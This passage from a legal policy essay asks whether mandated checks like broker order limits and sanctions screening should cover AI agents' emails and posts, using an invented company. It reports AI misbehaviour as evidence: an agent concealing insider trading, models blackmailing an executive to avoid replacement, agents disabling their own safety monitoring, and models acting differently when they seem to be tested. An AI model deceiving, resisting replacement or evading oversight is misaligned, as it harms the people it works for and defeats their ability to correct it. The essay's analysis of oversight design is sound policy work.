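Criminal liability requires more, but using an agent does not necessarily protect the people behind it. Enzer and colleagues warn that a company could be guilty of wilful blindness if it knew its agent dealt with poorly vetted parties in high-risk places and deliberately avoided screening them.

Under OFAC's penalty guidelines, the starting penalty for small automated payments also depends heavily on whether the company reports them. Suppose the agent buys from Alder 400 times, spending $120 in total, and the case is not egregious. If Fenn reports it, the starting penalty is half the value of the payments, or $60. If Fenn does not report it, the starting penalty is $1,000 for each payment under $1,000, or $400,000 in total. OFAC has wide discretion and might only send a warning letter. But the difference supports the advice of Enzer and colleagues that companies should prepare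 a procedure for reporting violations before their agents start paying.

### Where screening could stop the payment

Five parties could check Fenn's payment, and each sees something different:

| Party | What it could check | US legal position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fenn | Website, supplier's name, ownership, address | Strictly liable, but no rule requires it to screen |
| Wallet provider | Address and amount, before signing | May be liable if it holds the money or signs payments |
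| Facilitator | Both addresses and the amount | May be liable, depending on its control over the payment |
| Website | The payer's address | Of no use here, because the website's owner is the blocked party |
| Stablecoin issuer | Both addresses, against its own frozen list | May be liable, and must run a sanctions programme from 18 January 2027 |

New York's filtering rule requires any wallet provider or facilitator that the state licenses as a money transmitter under its banking law to run a sanctions filter. Otherwise, sanctions law penalises companies that handle a payment before the issuer does if the payment is forbidden, but doesn't require them to run a filter. It has long treated most banks the same way.

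Enzer and colleagues recommend checks at several points before settlement. A company can limit whom the agent may pay when it first grants the agent authority, program rules into the wallet, and screen the address again before signing. Chainalysis, Elliptic and TRM Labs all sell data that links addresses to sanctioned people, so a company like Fenn can buy this kind of check, but the fact that these products are on sale does not show how many blocked parties they catch. Even a tool that caught every address OFAC has published would miss Alder, whose address is not among them.

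Banks' filters already test payments without a person, and the same could happen before an agent's wallet signs a payment. Enzer and colleagues are therefore only partly right when they also argue that agents remove the traditional opportunities for vetting a payment because no person takes part in it. Reviewing the alerts does become harder. At $30 an hour, a five-minute review costs $2.50, more than eight times the price of the freight data. Fenn would do better to have the agent refuse any doubtful purchase, or to check each supplier once and reuse the result until the supplier's ownership or the sanctions list changes. The second option resembles the daily customer checks that the EU chose for instant payments, and it could reveal who owns Alder.

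x402 doesn't require Fenn to use outside companies that would run these checks. Fenn can hold the wallet's keys on its own computer, and the website can submit the transfer without a separate facilitator. The issuer's smart contract is then the only outside check, whereas a trader's order always goes through a broker before it reaches the exchange. An issuer can freeze large sums once somebody has identified the addresses that hold them. In 2026 Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, worked with US law enforcement to freeze about $344 million in wallets linked to Iran's central bank, and OFAC then added two of the addresses to its list. Until somebody connects Alder's address to its owner, the contract will process Fenn's 30-cent payment like any other transfer.

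## Should the law require similar checks around other AI agents?

An argument for extending mandated checks from orders and payments to the other things AI agents do needs five premises:

1. An agent's own dispositions are not enough to keep it within the law.
2. Its important actions pass through points that somebody controls.
3. A check at such a point can recognise an illegal action from what is visible there.
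4. The law can hold the gatekeeper responsible and keep it from weakening the check.
5. Wrongful stops and delays cost less than the harm the check prevents.

Whether the premises hold depends on what the agent is doing. Suppose Fenn Imports, the invented furniture company, lets its agent handle most of its office work, and in one week the agent does four things:

- It orders 400,000 shares when the finance director wanted 4,000.
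- It pays $8,000 to Dorel Tarkhovin, the invented businessman on OFAC's list.
- It emails Marlow Tables, a rival: "Our oak table goes to $899 in March. Hope that helps your planning."
- It posts on Fenn's website that a former supplier treated its timber with a banned pesticide.

The verdicts below are inferences from how the two existing checks work.

| Premise | Share order | Payment | Email | Post |
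|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training is not enough | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 2. Somebody controls the route | Yes, a broker | Usually, a bank or issuer | Only sometimes | Only sometimes |
| 3. Illegality is visible | Size yes, intent no | Listed name yes, hidden owner no | Rarely | Hardly ever |
| 4. A gatekeeper can be responsible | Yes | Yes | Mainly Fenn itself | US law mostly protects platforms |
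| 5. Wrongful stops are worth it | Yes | Depends on the filter | Only for a narrow check | Probably not |

### Whether training is enough

Evidence that training alone can fail goes back several years. In a 2023 experiment, GPT-4, acting as a trading agent, made an insider trade and concealed the reason, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulating Algorithmic Accountability in Financial Advising* (2025). *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes later tests in which Anthropic put 16 models in simulated companies and threatened to replace them or gave them goals that conflicted with their employer's. Every major model did something harmful in at least some runs, such as blackmailing an executive. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not end it.

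Those models are now old, but in October 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Hernandez Delgado cites an encouraging study in which eight models received 322 requests for help in breaking the laws of war. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the requests, and the best refused more than 98%. But the requests were blatant, and a determined user can try again. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, a user who made 35 attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

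The premise is only that dispositions are not enough on their own, which even supporters of law-following AI accept. It applies equally to all four of the agent's actions, so it cannot show which of them need a check.

### Where a check could go

Fenn's share order has to go through a broker, and its payment needs a bank or at least a stablecoin issuer. Each gatekeeper controls something the agent needs, such as access to an exchange.

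Email is different because anyone can run a mail server. Fenn's message may well pass through a large provider, but it doesn't have to, and Fenn can host its own website. If the law made large providers check messages, people with something to hide could move to a server that doesn't check them, or to an encrypted app whose operator can't read what they send. Tornado Cash is the extreme case because it has no operator at all.

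The software that carries out the agent's decisions is a more promising place for a check. A language model produces text, and a separate program turns that text into an order or an email. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), a paper on agents that trade options, recommends putting limits on position size and daily losses in this program, where the model cannot rewrite them. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) recommends keeping an agent's credentials out of its prompts and having them permit as little as possible. The same design would work for email. The agent would write the message, and a program it could not alter would hold the password and either send the message or block it.

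With that arrangement, nearly everything an agent does passes through a point controlled by whoever runs the agent. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home can leave the check out, and so can Fenn if nobody inspects its systems. The rule would mainly reach companies that try to obey the law. That is still useful, because Citigroup and Knight Capital were not trying to break the law.

The law could also create a new gate. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacks a certificate of lawful behaviour. An uncertified agent would then lose valuable access, much as an unregistered broker loses access to an exchange. However, the certificate would cover the agent in general rather than each action, so a certified agent could still send the email to Marlow.

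### What a check can see

The analogy with finance mostly fails for other AI agents because the financial checks rely on violations that are visible in the message itself. The order for 400,000 shares exceeds a simple size limit, and Tarkhovin's name is on a published list. Even in finance, a check misses illegality that depends on facts outside the message, such as a company's hidden owner or a trader's plan to cancel an order. *TradeGauntlet* (2026) tests controls around trading agents in a simulated market. It can detect patterns of orders that resemble manipulation, but acknowledges that these patterns do not establish the intent to cancel, which is what matters to the CFTC.

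Both existing checks work because people did the difficult legal work beforehand. OFAC decided that nobody may deal with Tarkhovin and published the name, and the broker set a maximum number of shares, so the software only has to compare an action with a list or a number.

Nobody has done that work for Fenn's email, and its legality depends on facts that are not in it:

- If Marlow also buys tables from Fenn to resell, the email may be an ordinary price quotation to a customer.
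- If the two firms' directors agreed over lunch to raise prices together, it helps to carry out a cartel.
- If they have agreed nothing, it may be an invitation to fix prices, which US authorities can pursue even if Marlow never answers.

The wording is the same in all three cases. Firms that have already made a deal can also choose harmless wording, such as "See you in March".

The post about the supplier is even harder to check, because it is defamatory only if it is false, and reading it won't reveal what the supplier put on its timber. In the United States, the supplier would also have to show that whoever published the post was at fault in some way, such as by being careless about the facts.

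An authority can sometimes answer a question like this with a list that software can check. Once a court has found a statement defamatory and ordered Fenn not to repeat it, software could stop the agent from posting it again. US telemarketers already have to check phone numbers against the national Do Not Call Registry, a list of people who have opted out. These checks work for speech because somebody else has already decided each case, so they can't stop a new false statement.

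A check can also count messages without analyzing their content. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent safety, warns that one planted instruction could make an agent with email access send mass emails. An hourly cap on emails, like the cap European trading firms must place on messages to an exchange, would limit that damage, but it would not stop a single harmful email.

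### Using a language model as the check

A second AI model could read each email before it goes out. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that earlier legal scholars imagined translating a few rules into computer code, whereas current models can reason about laws as written. If the second model had Fenn's customer list and recent correspondence, it might well detect that Marlow is a rival with no reason to receive a price.

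This would be a system-level control, and it would recognise far more than a filter could, but it would lose some of the qualities that make the existing checks dependable. An examiner can test a size limit by sending one oversized order. A language model may stop an email and then pass the same request when it is worded slightly differently, so a few successful tests prove much less. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI agents in financial markets, describes a milder version of this problem. Even when developers use a language model only to translate written policies into rules, a layer that should be predictable becomes less so.

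The checking model would also have to read text that an outsider may have written to mislead it. If it came from the same developer as the agent, the two might make the same mistakes. It could judge the email properly only if it saw most of what the agent saw, which would give another system access to Fenn's private files.

*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) takes the opposite approach of making the check as rigid as possible. It proposes testing each action of a financial agent against rules written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. It promises regulators mathematical proof that "erroneous orders cannot physically reach the market". But such a proof shows only that an action follows the written rules. If Fenn's broker had set the limit at 500,000 shares, the system could have proved that the mistaken order complied and then sent it. In the example of the post, the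 check lacks a fact about some timber that logic cannot supply.

### Who would be responsible

A broker is a separate business from its customer, and the market access rule bars the customer from controlling the checks. Even so, the SEC accused Lek Securities of loosening its controls to please its highest-paying customer.

Fenn runs the agent and the software around it, so it is the obvious company to check the email, but it would profit from a cartel. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* calls for limits that the model cannot rewrite. Those limits protect Fenn against a faulty agent, but they don't protect Fenn's customers against Fenn, which can rewrite them at any time. The SEC would not accept that arrangement from a hedge fund. An outside firm could run the check, but Fenn would be paying it and could switch to a less strict one.

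In Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, Congress chose to generally protect websites from liability for what their users publish. Fenn can still be liable for its own post, but the company that hosts Fenn's website has little legal reason to check the post.

Financial firms partly address this by naming the people responsible. The financial markets standards body FMSB (2026) says that coders, traders and managers should be accountable for what their AI systems do, as they are for manual and electronic trading. It also warns that new uses of AI could outpace the controls meant for them. A named manager at Fenn would have a personal reason to keep a check working, though perhaps not if the chief executive wanted the cartel.

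Independent inspection would help more. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares future auditors of advanced AI models to accounting firms. The comparison is fair, but companies normally choose and pay their own accountants, which weakens the accountants' independence. *TradeGauntlet* cites FINRA guidance suggesting that someone other than the developers should test trading software, and states that its own evaluation does not meet that standard.

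Making a gatekeeper legally responsible may not change what it does. Researchers at a 2025 workshop on law-following AI, whose proceedings Lawfare published, noted that companies insure themselves against claims. Liability then improves behaviour only if insurers can price the risk accurately or make their customers reduce it. Some of the researchers argued that insurance does not seem to have done that in cybersecurity.

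### What wrongful stops would cost

A wrongly rejected order costs little to put right, while over-blocked payments cost bank customers a good deal more.

Emails would be expensive to review. Suppose a large company's agents send 200,000 emails a month to people outside the company, and a check holds 0.5% of them, or 1,000 emails. If a lawyer who costs $300 an hour needs 20 minutes for each, the reviews cost $100,000 a month. The lawyer's job is also harder than a bank reviewer's, because the bank reviewer can rule out most false matches on a sanctions list by checking a date of birth, while no single fact shows whether an email is part of a cartel.

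A narrower check might be worth having. The company could list its competitors and hold only emails to them that mention a price. If that left 30 emails a month, reviewing them would cost $3,000 a month, which is little compared with the harm a cartel can do. This resembles a broker's list of restricted securities. The check would pick out a small group of messages that are relatively likely to be illegal and leave the decision to a person. It would miss coded messages and conversations in person, but it would catch an agent that emails the company's prices to a competitor as a friendly gesture.

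Blocking too many statements from publication mainly harms readers, who never learn what they missed. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles law that made booksellers strictly liable for stocking obscene books, whether or not they knew what was in them. The court reasoned that booksellers would sell only books they had inspected, so the public would lose lawful books along with obscene ones. Banks under strict liability behave similarly. American courts are also especially hostile to laws that require approval before publication, so a compulsory defamation check on agents' posts would probably not survive, however good the software was.

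### The case for relying on the model

A model can weigh context that a filter doesn't receive. Suppose Fenn's director had told the agent, "Let Marlow know our price so we don't undercut each other." An agent trained to follow the law could refuse before writing an email that would need checking. It could also ask to see a laboratory report before accusing the supplier. O'Keefe and colleagues expect capable agents to look up the relevant law, follow changes to it and consult lawyers in difficult cases.

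The necessary legal skill has improved quickly. According to the Lawfare proceedings, an OpenAI model earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, and a later one earned several A+ grades in 2025. High exam grades don't show that a model will obey the law.

A model-level rule also handles the problem of intent better. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could treat an agent as breaking a rule, regardless of its intent, if it does the forbidden act when a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm. An agent can apply that standard to itself because it has the information, whereas a bank's filter has only the payment message.

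The law already regulates companies partly by imposing duties on the people who run them. O'Keefe and colleagues note that directors violate their duty to a company if they intentionally make it break the law, and that they must also watch for violations by others. The BNP Paribas case shows that inside knowledge is useful but not always enough, because compliance officers knew who the customers were but executives overruled them. A user might find it harder to overrule an AI agent that its developer trained to refuse than an employee who fears dismissal, but not if the user can retrain the model.

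### Hernandez Delgado's objections

Hernandez Delgado has doubts about the technology but accepts that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and points to Spanish and British investment funds that already have duties without being legal persons.

The most serious problem is "performative compliance", where an agent obeys the law during tests and stops when oversight weakens. Hernandez Delgado cites a study of 25 language models in which five responded to harmful requests at measurably different rates depending on whether they appeared to be in a test or in real use. If a law-following agent did the same, the certificate it earned before deployment would be misleading. Better tests, such as long, realistic tasks, can reduce the problem but cannot cover every situation. An outside check does not have this weakness, but in Fenn's case it would cover the order and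 the payment far better than the email.

Another objection is that an agent following the exact wording of a law may find a technically lawful way to do what the law was meant to prevent. An agent that follows the law's purpose instead has to make moral and social judgements. Hernandez Delgado argues that this returns developers to the problem of choosing values, which law-following was supposed to avoid.

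That seems only partly right. A tax accountant can work out the purpose of a tax they dislike, and courts settle disagreements about that purpose. Interpreting other people's values differs from choosing one's own, although the two can overlap in hard cases. Filters can fail to enforce even the letter of a rule, since an agent can split an order to stay under a size limit.

Hernandez Delgado also says that O'Keefe and colleagues give no technical reason why training an agent to follow the law should be easier than training it to follow any other set of values. This criticism is largely correct. O'Keefe and colleagues' strongest arguments for using law are that it is more legitimate than a developer's opinions and that people know where to find it. Those are good reasons to prefer law to other sets of values, but they don't make the training easier.

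Hernandez Delgado proposes combining law-following design with monitoring after deployment, limits on what agents can do, and the power to shut them down. Countries already maintain police and courts because some citizens will commit offences despite their upbringing. An AI agent should therefore be compared to a professional who usually obeys the law but sometimes breaks it, and who still needs to be audited despite having a good character.

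### The worry about perfect enforcement

A check that enforced the law too strictly could also cause problems. The Lawfare proceedings note that people often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they support, and cite a speed camera in Zurich that the city scrapped after it produced millions in fines. They also discuss research on automatic monitoring of compliance with European privacy law, which could lead to stricter enforcement than legislators ever expected.

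Legal systems probably also need some disobedience in order to develop, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. A company that thinks a rule is invalid sometimes breaks it to get a court ruling. If software makes the violation impossible, the company may have to find another way to bring the case, and an unpopular rule may last longer because nobody visibly breaks it.

Financial checks miss so much that this worry seems distant for now. They also cover narrow areas in which legislators want strict enforcement. Few people think a payment for missile parts should be tolerated the way police tolerate driving slightly over the speed limit.

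The worry grows as a requirement covers more laws. It applies especially to a model-level rule, because millions of copies of one model may all interpret a statute the same way. O'Keefe and colleagues ask what would happen if a single district judge could change how every law-following agent behaved. When five hundred brokers choose their own limits, the limits are inconsistent, but one broker's mistake does not carry over to the others. The workshop also raised the danger that an agent might learn to refuse men's requests more often than women's because men commit more violent crime.

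Legislators could reduce these risks by listing the laws that a check covers and letting people appeal against it. They could also apply the check only to agents, so that a person could still defy a rule personally and accept the consequences. That would preserve some freedom to disobey, but this freedom would shrink as agents take over more of the work.

### What lawmakers have proposed

California has gone furthest in requiring a check on individual decisions. Its "No Robo Bosses Act" bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the act has become law. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person "corroborate" its output (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). The employer must also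 tell the worker about the system's role when announcing the decision.

The Act requires a step between an AI system's output and the harm it could do, but a person performs that step, so it is not a mandated check in the sense used for orders and payments. The step suits dismissals, which are fairly rare and can wait a day. It will probably have the same weakness as the warnings at Citigroup, where a trader overrode 711 of them without reading them all. A manager who has to corroborate fifty decisions in a morning may start to approve them by habit.

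Trading is too fast for this approach. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that it was unrealistic to expect a person to review what trading agents do, according to Finance Magnates. The options under consideration include kill switches, which shut an agent down. FINRA already asks highly automated brokers what controls of that kind they use. A kill switch limits the damage after something has gone wrong, so it can supplement a check on each order but not replace it.

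Proposals in Congress mostly concern the agent or its developer. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would create a federal registry of trusted agents and require agents to act in their users' interests, as fiduciaries do (CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*). In July Warner followed it with a wider package on financial markets, banking and national security (PYMNTS's *Top Democrat Unveils Broad AI Agenda With Focus on Financial Risk*, 2026). Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

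A registry and a test before release both work like licences. They could keep the worst agents off the market, but they would not check Fenn's payment or its email. A fiduciary duty might even favour the wrong action in the email case, since a cartel would be in Fenn's interest. That duty would have to come second to the duty to obey the law, as it does for human agents.

In 2026, the Federal Reserve revised its guidance on the risks of banks' models. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* notes that the revised guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, although broader duties to manage risk may still apply.

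Researchers have been more willing than legislators to use the market access rule as a model. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* derives from it the general principle that any system with authority to place orders needs pre-trade limits, controlled access, monitoring and review. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* cites market access controls when it recommends risk budgets, independent monitoring and audit records for trading agents. Both apply the rule to trading, where the order contains the information required for a check. Extending the principle to email or publishing is a much bigger step than extending it to another kind of trading software.

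### Requiring both

A legislature could combine training with outside checks. It could require an outside check where a forbidden act can be identified by a list or a numerical limit, and elsewhere rely mainly on the model's own judgement, with liability afterwards. Training and an outside check would both apply to Fenn's share order and payment. The safeguards for its email would be the agent's inclination to obey the law, the ordinary risk of prosecution, and perhaps a narrow filter for prices sent to competitors. The only safeguards for its post would be the agent's judgement and the threat of a lawsuit.

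Two layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose agents receive 1,000 instructions to make forbidden payments and refuse 95% of them. A bank filter that catches 90% of the remaining 50 would let 5 through. But if most of those 50 went to companies like Alder Shipping, whose sanctioned owner is hidden, the agents and the filter would lack the same fact, and the filter might stop hardly any of them.

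Regulators would also need to test the agent and its controls separately. The records in *TradeGauntlet* distinguish between cases where a control stopped an agent's orders from trading with each other and cases where the agent itself made better choices. A firm that looks only at the final trades could easily confuse the two. It might wrongly conclude that its agent had learned to avoid such trades and move it to a market with weaker controls, where the agent's orders could trade with each other.

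Developers and banks may each rely too much on the other. A developer may put less effort into training an agent if a bank will screen its payments anyway, and a bank may relax its filter for agents with a good certificate. The EU accepts some such reliance between banks for instant payments, but it gives each bank a specific daily duty and sets a large fine for neglecting it. A law on agents would have to define each party's duties just as clearly.

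The form of liability should also depend on what the gatekeeper can see. Strict liability makes some sense for a payment to a person on a published list, because the bank can look the person up. But under strict liability, a company that screens emails for signs of a cartel would be punished for facts it had no way of knowing, and it would protect itself by blocking almost any email that mentioned a price. A duty to have reasonable controls, like the one brokers have, would fit that case better. Someone would still have to define reasonable controls for emails, and regulators have struggled to do that even for trading orders.
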